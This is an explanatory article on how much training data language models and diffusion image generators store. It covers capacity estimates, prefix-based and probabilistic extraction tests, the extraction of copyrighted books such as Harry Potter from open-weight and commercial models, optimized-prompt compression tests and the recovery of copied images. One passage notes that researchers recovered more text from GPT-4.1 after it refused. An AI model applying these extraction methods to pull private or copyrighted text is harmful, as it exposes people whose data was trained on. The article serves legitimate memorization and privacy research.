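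Morris and colleagues also gave the models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they completed it exactly. With very small datasets, the models completed every passage. As the dataset grew, the rate of exact completions fell but leveled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for passages the models had never seen. Some passages, such as lists and stock phrases, are predictable enough that a model can complete them without having stored them. An exact match therefore isn't enough evidence of memorization, and an extraction test needs unseen passages as a control.

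Large models can still store text verbatim, and researchers have extracted long passages from deployed ones. The experiment used small models, short passages and unusually clean data, while real training sets contain many duplicates. The average can also be low even if a model has heavily memorized a few items. When Morris and colleagues ranked the passages by how much a model had memorized about each, most of the top passages contained rare words, including strings of Japanese in a mostly English dataset.

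### The choice of reference model

The Japanese strings also show that a weak reference model can make general knowledge look like memorization. A reference trained on little Japanese needs many bits to encode a Japanese sentence, so if a trained model predicts the sentence well, the measure counts nearly all of it as memorized. A reference that predicts Japanese well would need fewer bits, and the same trained model would appear to have memorized less.

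The opposite error matters more for famous texts. Suppose a 30-token passage from *Hamlet* takes 90 bits under a reference model trained on English text that excludes the play, and 4 bits under the trained model. The trained model has memorized 86 bits. Now suppose the reference model has also memorized *Hamlet* and needs only 5 bits. The formula gives 1 bit of memorization and counts the other 85 as generalization, although the trained model hasn't changed and can still reproduce the passage.

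Large reference models are more likely to have memorized a test passage, because the models that predict text best have also stored the most of it. In the FineWeb experiments, the reference model's training text presumably included the passages being tested. That probably did little harm, since each passage occurred once among many others, but using such a reference model would be a serious mistake when testing a novel that thousands of websites quote.

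Training a reference model without the text in question would help if someone could find and remove every quotation of it. It would not settle whether a famous line is part of the general pattern. Knowing "To be or not to be" helps a model predict new English text because people keep quoting it, just as stored answers to recurring quiz questions count toward EDL. It is reasonable to count the line as general knowledge when the goal is to predict performance on new text. Doing so would hide the memorization that a copyright or privacy question is about, so the right reference for those questions is a model that has never seen the text in any form.

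### A storage budget

Although these measurements differ, they give a rough limit on what a model of a given size can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers now train models of that size on about 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over those tokens, that capacity comes to about 0.002 bits per token.

But the model doesn't have to spread its 28.8 billion bits of storage evenly over the training text. A novel has around 100,000 tokens. If a model trained on English needs 3 bits per token to encode a novel it hasn't seen, it has to store 300,000 bits to reproduce the novel exactly. The 28.8 billion bits would then hold about 96,000 complete novels, which would make up only 0.064% of the training text.

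This is an upper estimate because it assumes the model uses all its capacity to store novels. The figure of 3 bits per token assumes the model already knows English, which also takes up capacity. If half the capacity goes to general knowledge, the rest can hold 48,000 novels. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, since a model with 8 billion parameters is 400 times the size of the largest one Morris and colleagues trained on random strings. They have some indirect evidence to support the extrapolation. They used capacity to predict how well an outsider could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data, and the predictions were fairly accurate for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

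Applying the same calculation to an image generator also assumes that 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure measured on transformers trained on random tokens, applies to a different kind of network trained on images. If it does, a model with a billion parameters, about the size of Stable Diffusion, can store 3.6 billion bits. A 20-kilobyte image takes 160,000 bits, so the model could store 22,500 of them, or about one in 100,000 of the 2.3 billion images in laion2B-en. If 2 kilobytes were enough for a recognizable copy, it could store 225,000.

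| Bits per parameter | Source of the figure | Novels in 8 billion parameters | 20-kilobyte images in 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nguyen and colleagues, one-layer models | 13,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.785 | Song and Ye | 21,000 | 4,900 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li | 53,000 | 12,500 |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues | 96,000 | 22,500 |

The image column is the less certain of the two. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. They trained several models of each size on separate samples of ImageNet and measured how much a generated image reveals about which model produced it. An image copied from a model's training sample identifies that model, whereas models that have all learned the same general distribution produce almost indistinguishable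 images.

As the training sets grew, the models shifted gradually from copying to generalizing, over more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. These results can't be converted into bits per parameter, because they measure information in the generated images and not in the weights. However, the training-set size at which the shift happened grew roughly in proportion to the width of the network. The number of parameters usually grows faster than the width, so multiplying the parameter count by 3.6 bits may overstate what a large image model can hold.

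Even the lowest row of the table leaves room for thousands of complete works, but the amount in every row is a tiny fraction of the training data. The average limits the total a model can store but doesn't show which items it has stored. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, makes a similar point about the word "compression", arguing that where a model has memorized something, compression preserves specific training data with high fidelity.

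Which items a model stores depends on how it was trained. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained memorized strings roughly in order of how often they appeared. In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the strings halfway through training. The models learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest could memorize some strings after seeing them once. By the end, the models had forgotten the original set, although they had as many parameters as before.

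The training method can matter as much as the order of the data. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training examples and trained the same adapter in two ways. It stored 92% of the bits in the secrets when trained to imitate the answers, but none when trained by reinforcement, which rewarded answers it had generated itself, because it rarely generated a secret that could be rewarded.

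## Checking language models for stored text

To find out which passages a model has stored, researchers try to get the model to output them. The standard extraction test consists of the first three steps below, and a careful one adds the fourth:

1. Choose a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, called the prefix.
3. Check whether it continues with the other 50, called the suffix.
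4. Do the same with comparable passages that the model can't have seen, such as text written after its training ended.

In the most common version, discoverable extraction, the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The passage counts as extracted only if the model's output matches the whole suffix.

Many studies skip step 4 or treat it as an informal check. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show why it matters with a deliberately flawed test. They put Wikipedia passages in the prompt and asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, to repeat them. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written after its training, so the first figure alone is not evidence of memorization.

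The same mistake can happen in a serious test if the suffix is short. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of the model 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia entries in its training data and from 5,000 later entries. The last column of the table shows the false-positive rate they calculated from the later set.

| Length of suffix | Training passages completed exactly | False-positive rate |
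|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten-token suffixes, predictable text could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only one later passage, which repeated older text.

### Early extraction results

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had the model generate a large amount of text, selected samples to which it assigned unusually high probability, and checked whether these came from its training data. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), their simplest method found only nine confirmed examples. They found many more by comparing GPT-2's probabilities with those of other models, which filters out text that any model could easily predict.

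Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that the share of text they could extract rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in a given factor added about the same number of percentage points. The pattern was less consistent across model families.

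In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models of different sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The smallest could complete the openings of 76,648 training documents, and the largest, with roughly eight times as many weights, could complete 175,813.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) examined what an outsider could recover without having the training data. The researchers extracted gigabytes of text from open models and shorter passages from ChatGPT, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters. Because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, they counted an output as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that the company had probably used.

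### Probabilities and near matches

Discoverable extraction gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can miss stored text that ordinary sampling would produce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given a prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%. A slightly different version has a probability of 14.8%, so greedy decoding picks that version and the test is scored as a failure. Ordinary sampling would still produce the exact text about one time in seven.

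Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed calculating the probability of the suffix. For a passage with tokens x₁ to x₁₀₀, this is

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

A single pass of the model over the passage gives all 50 token probabilities, so computing p requires no sampling. Even when every token has a probability of 90%, their product p is only about 0.5%.

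This is the code length in another form, because the suffix takes −log₂ p bits. Researchers often count a suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to 10 bits, or 0.2 bits per token. At 3 bits per token, 50 tokens from an unfamiliar novel would take 150 bits. (In practice, researchers usually let the model choose only among its 40 most probable tokens, which changes these figures a little.)

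Probabilistic extraction still misses copies with small changes. In the *Gatsby* example, three close versions of the suffix have a combined probability of 36%. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for near matches on Wikipedia, the share of passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases, the near copies had a combined probability of over 85% while the exact text had a probability of zero, which can happen if one token of the original isn't among the 40 most likely tokens. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that models in the Pythia family memorize a lot of text early in training. It also questions whether an exact match is a robust definition of memorization.

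A measure can also be so loose that it counts too much text as memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. One of them recovered 56% of randomly hidden tokens but only 0.37% of snippets in full. Most of the correct tokens were probably easy to guess from the visible words around them.

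### Books in open-weight models

Average extraction rates are usually low, but a model with a low average may still have memorized entire books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest to include both popular and obscure titles. In each book they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's text, counted in characters, that falls within at least one extracted suffix.

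The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta trained both Llama models on Books3, and Pythia's developers used it too.

| Model | Book | Coverage, p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
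| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books tested had coverage below 2%, even at the lower threshold of 0.1%. At that threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49%, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 4% and 6%. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not said whether they used Books3. Meta used it for every Llama model, yet newer versions tended to memorize more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

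Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* in one continuous run when given only the first few words. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting.

Llama 3.1 70B has a fairly high file-size ratio of about 430. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and its training text of about 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 60 terabytes. This ratio covers the whole training set, so it doesn't distinguish between individual books such as *1984* and *Sandman Slim*. The model had ample room to store both, since a novel needs only about a millionth of the capacity that Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter implies for a model of this size.

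The controls support these results. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the only passages the model produced from one Books3 title were widely quoted ones, such as verses from the King James Bible. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, far below the 10⁻³ threshold for extraction.

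### Books in commercial models

Companies train their commercial models to refuse some requests and often filter the output, so results for open-weight models may not carry over. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. To avoid counting coincidences, they included only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

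| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of its stored text in further runs, so the figure understates how much it had memorized.

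Storage was as uneven here as in the open-weight models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of four books, including *1984*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published at the end of July 2025, after their training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

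GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it retold the opening scene in different words, with the same characters and a pale figure emerging from the trees. This is probably memorization that a verbatim test can't detect, because the plot of a novel is specific to that book rather than a general pattern of English. The model could have learned the plot from summaries and reviews as well as from the novel.

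### The adversarial compression ratio

In the tests on open-weight models, the prompt usually contains half of the passage. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) instead proposes looking for the shortest prompt of any kind, even gibberish, that makes the model output a given text exactly. It divides the number of tokens in the text by the number in that prompt and calls the result the adversarial compression ratio (ACR). A training passage counts as memorized if its ACR is above 1. The ratio is called "adversarial" because a search program optimizes the prompt. The program can't try every prompt, so it may miss the shortest one and underestimate the ACR.

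The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is 17 tokens long for Llama 2 13B. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce it with a 14-token prompt of names and word fragments that have no apparent connection to hockey. The ACR is therefore at least 17 ÷ 14, or 1.21, and the line counts as memorized.

The ratios on larger samples were as expected. *Rethinking LLM memorization* (Schwarzschild, 2024) reports that famous quotations had high ratios, while random strings and news articles published after the models were trained did not compress. Sentences from Wikipedia fell in between.

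But strings that follow a rule, which a model needn't have stored, can score far higher. Schwarzschild acknowledges that a chat model can count from 1 to 1000 on request. If each number and comma takes one token, the output is about 2,000 tokens long. With an eight-token prompt, the ACR is about 250, roughly 200 times the ratio for Gretzky's line. A request to repeat one word 500 times also produces a high ratio. Schwarzschild sets such cases aside because the measure is meant for creative works. He also mentions that the test could require an ACR higher than the text's ratio under an ordinary compressor such as gzip. That would help with the repeated word, which gzip compresses well, but much less with counting, because gzip can't use the rule.

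Ordinary sentences can cause false positives too. Cooper and colleagues found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after Llama 2 was trained. The remark's ACR is 1.05. They accepted any prompt that gave the tokens an average probability of 90%, at which the model would produce the whole remark only about 9% of the time, so this isn't quite a counterexample to the original definition. They had loosened the criterion because in 11 of 16 runs the published software reported a success that the model couldn't reproduce. The prompt also contained several words from the remark.

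The ACR counts tokens instead of bits. A token chosen freely from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so a 22-token prompt can carry up to 330. A 23-token English sentence, at 3 to 5 bits per token, takes only about 70 to 115. An optimized prompt may therefore have room to specify the whole sentence, even for a model that has never seen it, so an ACR slightly above 1 is weak evidence of storage. *Harry Potter* is a much clearer case. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt was six tokens long, which is at most about 100 bits with that model's larger vocabulary. The researchers added only chapter headings, so the other 80,000 or so words must have come from the weights.

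### Completing text that was removed from the training data

A model can sometimes complete a passage exactly even though that passage was not in its training data. Liu and colleagues collected the document openings for which a model could produce the next 25 tokens from the first 25. They deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

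Most of these completions seem to come from similar text left in the training data rather than from generalization. Liu and colleagues searched that data for a random sample of the sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, such as copies with small differences in wording. When they filtered more strictly, deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share of sequences that the new model could complete fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a smaller OLMo model and found that many of the memorized texts were software licenses and other boilerplate. The web has many copies of such texts with different names and dates, so deleting one exact version leaves others.

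Some researchers conclude from results like these that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that completing a near-duplicate of a training passage is still memorization, because the near-duplicate is in effect training text. They criticize Liu and colleagues for not removing near-duplicates, which is a little unfair because finding them was one of that paper's main results. The two groups mostly disagree about what should count as training data. The Roman numerals are a genuine false positive, which a control with unseen text would detect, because a model can continue that kind of pattern whether or not it has seen the passage.

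Near-duplicates also limit what developers can achieve by removing exact copies from their training data, because a model can piece a text together from imperfect copies. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues further trained models on many corrupted copies of a single new text. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the original exactly when random tokens had replaced about half the tokens in every copy, although a search of the training data for long exact matches would have found none.

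### What a failed extraction leaves open

A model may have stored a passage even if a test fails to extract it. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% from the same weights with 800-token prefixes.

The usual threshold of 0.1% also misses a lot of stored text. In a 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four books by testing the model on a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1 was trained. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They removed passages that quoted older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest probability of any remaining suffix as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, about 1.8 to 1.4 bits per token.

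| Book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none | not reported |

By this measure the model had memorized more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would output only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, and at a thousand attempts per second that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A model can therefore hold a lot of information about a text without ever outputting that text in practice.

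The figures near the threshold are less certain. A single newer book doesn't give a guaranteed error rate, and a famous older novel may be easier to predict because the model was trained on summaries and discussions of it. The figures in the last column are safer for that reason and not much lower.

A long match that controls can't explain is good evidence that a model has stored a particular text. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't stored it, especially if the test ended because the model refused.

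### Why an accurate model may need to store rare examples

Extraction shows that a small model can contain its training examples, but it doesn't show that the model fails to generalize. Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may have to memorize some examples to be as accurate as possible on new ones. By his definition, a learner has memorized an example's label if the trained model predicts it correctly but would probably have got it wrong without that example in its training data.

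The argument depends on the data having a "long tail" of rare cases. Suppose the training set has 10,000 photographs of birds, and 1,000 rare species each account for one in 10,000 of all bird photographs. Each rare species has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training set, so about 370 of them do. Together, those 370 species make up 3.7% of new photographs. If photographs of other birds offer no clue to these species' names, a model that ignores examples it saw only once will get that 3.7% wrong, while a model that memorizes those examples can get many of the new photographs right.

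A learning algorithm can't identify which one-off examples will be useful. Some have the wrong label, and others show a bird that will never turn up again. The review *SoK* (2023) notes that models probably memorize all such examples, and that how strongly a model has memorized one doesn't show whether it helps with anything else. If most of the labels are right, memorizing all the one-off examples is still better than ignoring them.

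There is some empirical evidence for this. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's idea on language tasks and found that removing the most memorized training examples reduced accuracy on new data more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

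Feldman's argument is also about labels, not long passages. The closest equivalent for a language model is a rare fact, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, which may appear on only one page of the training data. To answer a question about the birthplace, the model has to store that fact but not the wording of the page. By contrast, many pages quote *Harry Potter*, so storing its exact words can help a model predict other pages that quote it.

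## Checking image generators for stored images

Image generators can reproduce their training data too, but a copied image rarely matches the original in every pixel, so researchers need a test that doesn't require an exact match. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. In each training step, a program adds random noise to a training image, and the network estimates that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a caption.

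### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

Training minimizes the average squared error of the network's estimates. For a finite set of training images x₁ to x_N, the estimate with the smallest possible error has an exact formula, which Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) derive in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image z is

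Σ wₙ xₙ, where wₙ is proportional to exp(−‖z − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level, ‖z − xₙ‖ is the distance between the noisy image and training image n, and the weights wₙ add up to 1. The best guess is therefore an average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy image.

Suppose there are only two training images, each a single pixel, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel has a value of 0.6. At a noise level of 0.5, the white image gets 60% of the weight, so the best guess is a gray of 0.6. At a noise level of 0.1, it gets 99.995% of the weight, so the best guess is almost white. As the noise level falls during generation, the picture moves toward the nearest training image, which gives that image still more weight, until the picture is a copy of it.

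A diffusion model that reached the optimum of its training objective would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that anything original in the model's output must therefore come from the network's failure to reach that optimum. Image classifiers are different because they can fit every training label and still do well on new images.

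*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore splits generalization into novelty, meaning that the generated images are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they look as if they came from the same source as the training images. Neither is enough alone, since pure noise is perfectly novel and a copy has high fidelity.

### Extracting images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

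Nasr and colleagues searched for copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as follows:

1. They used a network called CLIP to describe each of 160 million training images with 512 numbers, and treated images with very similar descriptions as near-duplicates.
2. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated images and used their captions as prompts.
3. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.
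4. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another, because different starting noise normally leads to different pictures.
5. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images.

To compare two pictures in step 4, the researchers divided each into 16 tiles, measured the distance between tiles in the same position, and used the largest distance. Otherwise, many unrelated pictures would have been rated as similar because they had the same gray background.

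The researchers counted a picture as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15. This distance is the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The researchers found 94 copies this way and 13 more by looking through the 1,000 most suspicious pictures. They give the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Most of the copies (58%) were photographs of a recognizable person, and the rest were mainly products, logos and posters.

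They also tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights. For both models, they ran a second search that targeted unusual training images instead of duplicated ones.

| Model | Training images targeted | Copies recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

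Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion. The results for duplicated images are weak evidence of this, because the Imagen test used only the 1,000 most duplicated images, where copying is most likely. The searches for unusual images are easier to compare, and the three images that Imagen copied each appeared only once in its training data. Imagen has more weights than Stable Diffusion and trained for longer on fewer images, so it isn't clear which of these caused it to memorize more.

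At 20 kilobytes each, 109 images would take up about one two-thousandth of Stable Diffusion's file, so the file has room for them even though it averages 1.9 bytes per training image.

The count of 109 is a lower bound. The researchers tried the captions of only about 0.2% of the training images. A caption that produced a copy 1% of the time would yield about five copies in 500 attempts, too few for step 4 to flag. The distance criterion also misses copies with changed colors or a shifted subject. However, 109 out of 350,000 is not the rate for the whole training set, because the search favored duplicated images. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates.

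Later searches found more stored images. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 500 prompts, compiled by Ryan Webster, that lead the first version of Stable Diffusion to copy all or part of a training image. With these prompts, the model tends to produce the same picture whatever noise it starts from. The researchers measured how much the prompt changes the network's noise estimates, which doesn't require access to the training data. From the first ten steps of generating a single picture, they could identify 94% of the memorized prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

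### A closer look with small models

Small models allowed Nasr and colleagues to compare every generated picture with every training image. They trained 16 models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 images, and generated about a million pictures. A fixed distance no longer identified copies, because nearly all pairs closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. So they counted a picture as a copy only if its distance to one training image was unusually small compared with its distances to the 50 nearest training images. This comparison serves the same purpose as the control with unseen text in a language-model test.

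"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" recovered 1,280 different training images from CIFAR-10, or 2.6% of the dataset. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates and training a new model reduced the number to 986, so duplication explains only part of the copying.

The models also retained traces of images that they did not reproduce. The researchers compared a model's error on an image with the errors of other models, some trained on that image and some not, and could often tell whether the image was in the model's training set. They correctly identified 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Recognizing an image may take far less information than reproducing it, so this doesn't mean that the models had stored 71% of the dataset.

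In another comparison, two publicly available diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 CIFAR-10 images in about a million attempts each. Five generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, reproduced between 49 and 150 each. The difference may come from training, because a diffusion model learns by reconstructing its training images, while the generator in an adversarial network never receives them as input.

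Gu and colleagues report that a diffusion model trained on all of CIFAR-10 produced no copies. But they checked 10,000 images, and at the rates above one would expect only two or three copies in that many.

### Copies of part of an image

Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable picture of him, but Nasr and colleagues found no training image within a distance of 0.3 of it. The model has evidently learned what he looks like from many photographs without copying any one of them. As with a famous line from *Hamlet*, whether to call this memorization depends on whether the concern is general performance or privacy.

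Other pictures combine copied and new parts. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues drew attention to this in 2022 by comparing generated pictures with training images using looser standards of similarity. Webster later separated three kinds of copying, as Wen and colleagues explain. In the first, a caption produces the image it was paired with in training. In the second, it produces an image that had a different caption. The third, which Webster calls template copying, keeps part of a training image but varies details such as the colors.

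Template copying can be harmless, as when the shared part is a plain background, or serious, as when it is a copyrighted character. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, therefore use a program that separates each picture's main subject from its background. They first compare the whole generated picture with a training image. If the two don't match, they compare the subjects and then the backgrounds.

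When researchers generated 20 pictures from each of Webster's prompts, the pictures from a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. They take this as a sign that memorization is more widespread than earlier tests suggested. But the matched images tend to come in groups that look alike, such as a flooring company's product photographs. If 17 training images are nearly the same, small variations in the output could change which one matches best, even if the model has stored only their common design.

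The tests of existing remedies are more convincing. Researchers had tried to remove memorized images by switching off specific neurons or pruning weights. These changes worked against full copies, but the generators often still copied the main subject of an image. Anyone who searched only for full copies would have concluded that the remedies worked.

### Dataset size

The same network can copy its training images when it has few of them and produce new pictures when it has many. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. After removing near-duplicates, they trained a separate network with 7.6 million weights on each of two sets of face photographs with no images in common. Both networks then generated pictures from the same starting noise.

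| Images in each training set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network copies its own training images |
| 1,000 | The faces resemble training images, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Both networks produce nearly the same new face |

The last row is some of the best evidence in this field that a model has generalized. Two networks that share no training images can't both produce the same face by copying a training image. A few starting points did lead the networks to different faces, and two networks could also agree because they make the same mistakes. Still, the results show that not every picture from a diffusion model is a disguised copy.

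A rough calculation suggests that storage capacity plays a part. If these networks can store 3.6 bits per weight, the figure measured on language models, each can hold about 3.4 megabytes. That is 34 kilobytes per image for a training set of 100 images, which is more than an uncompressed 80 × 80 color image needs, but only 34 bytes per image for a training set of 100,000.

Capacity doesn't explain why the networks learned faces so well from so few examples. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same random way and trained a network on the result. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on the scrambled faces, because it could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and scramble them again. The trained network did much worse. The networks seem to generalize well from ordinary photographs because their design suits images in which neighboring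 pixels are related. Scrambling the pixels doesn't change the number of images or weights, so the file-size ratio stays the same.

Captions can affect copying as much as the number of images does. Gu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. A model trained with these labels copied training images in more than 65% of its pictures, compared with 0% for the original model. The labels probably act as lookup keys, letting the network connect a particular label with a particular image. A long, unusual caption may do the same in a text-to-image model. Both models trained on 50,000 images, so the increase in copying would hardly show up in a file-size ratio.

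### Training time

A network large enough to memorize its training images may not have trained long enough to do so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale photographs of faces. The networks began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set. With 1,024 photographs, it began after roughly 300,000 steps, so the network produced good new faces for about 200,000 steps before it began to copy.

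Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with larger training sets even when they used every photograph in every training step. All the networks had then processed each of their photographs equally often by any given step, so the delay did not arise because networks with larger training sets had processed each photograph fewer times.

Their explanation is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. At low noise levels, the perfect denoiser changes abruptly when the nearest training image changes from one to another. The network first learns a smooth approximation of this function, which works about as well on new images as on training images. Much later, it learns the abrupt changes, and its output turns into copies. *First Learn, Then Memorize*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, also attributes this order to the preference for smooth functions.

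These results undermine step 2 of the four-step inference, that a model must have learned shared patterns because it lacks room for its data. A network trained on 1,024 faces produces new faces after 200,000 steps but has begun to copy by 2 million. Its number of weights and file-size ratio are the same at both points, so it already had enough room to memorize when it was producing new faces.

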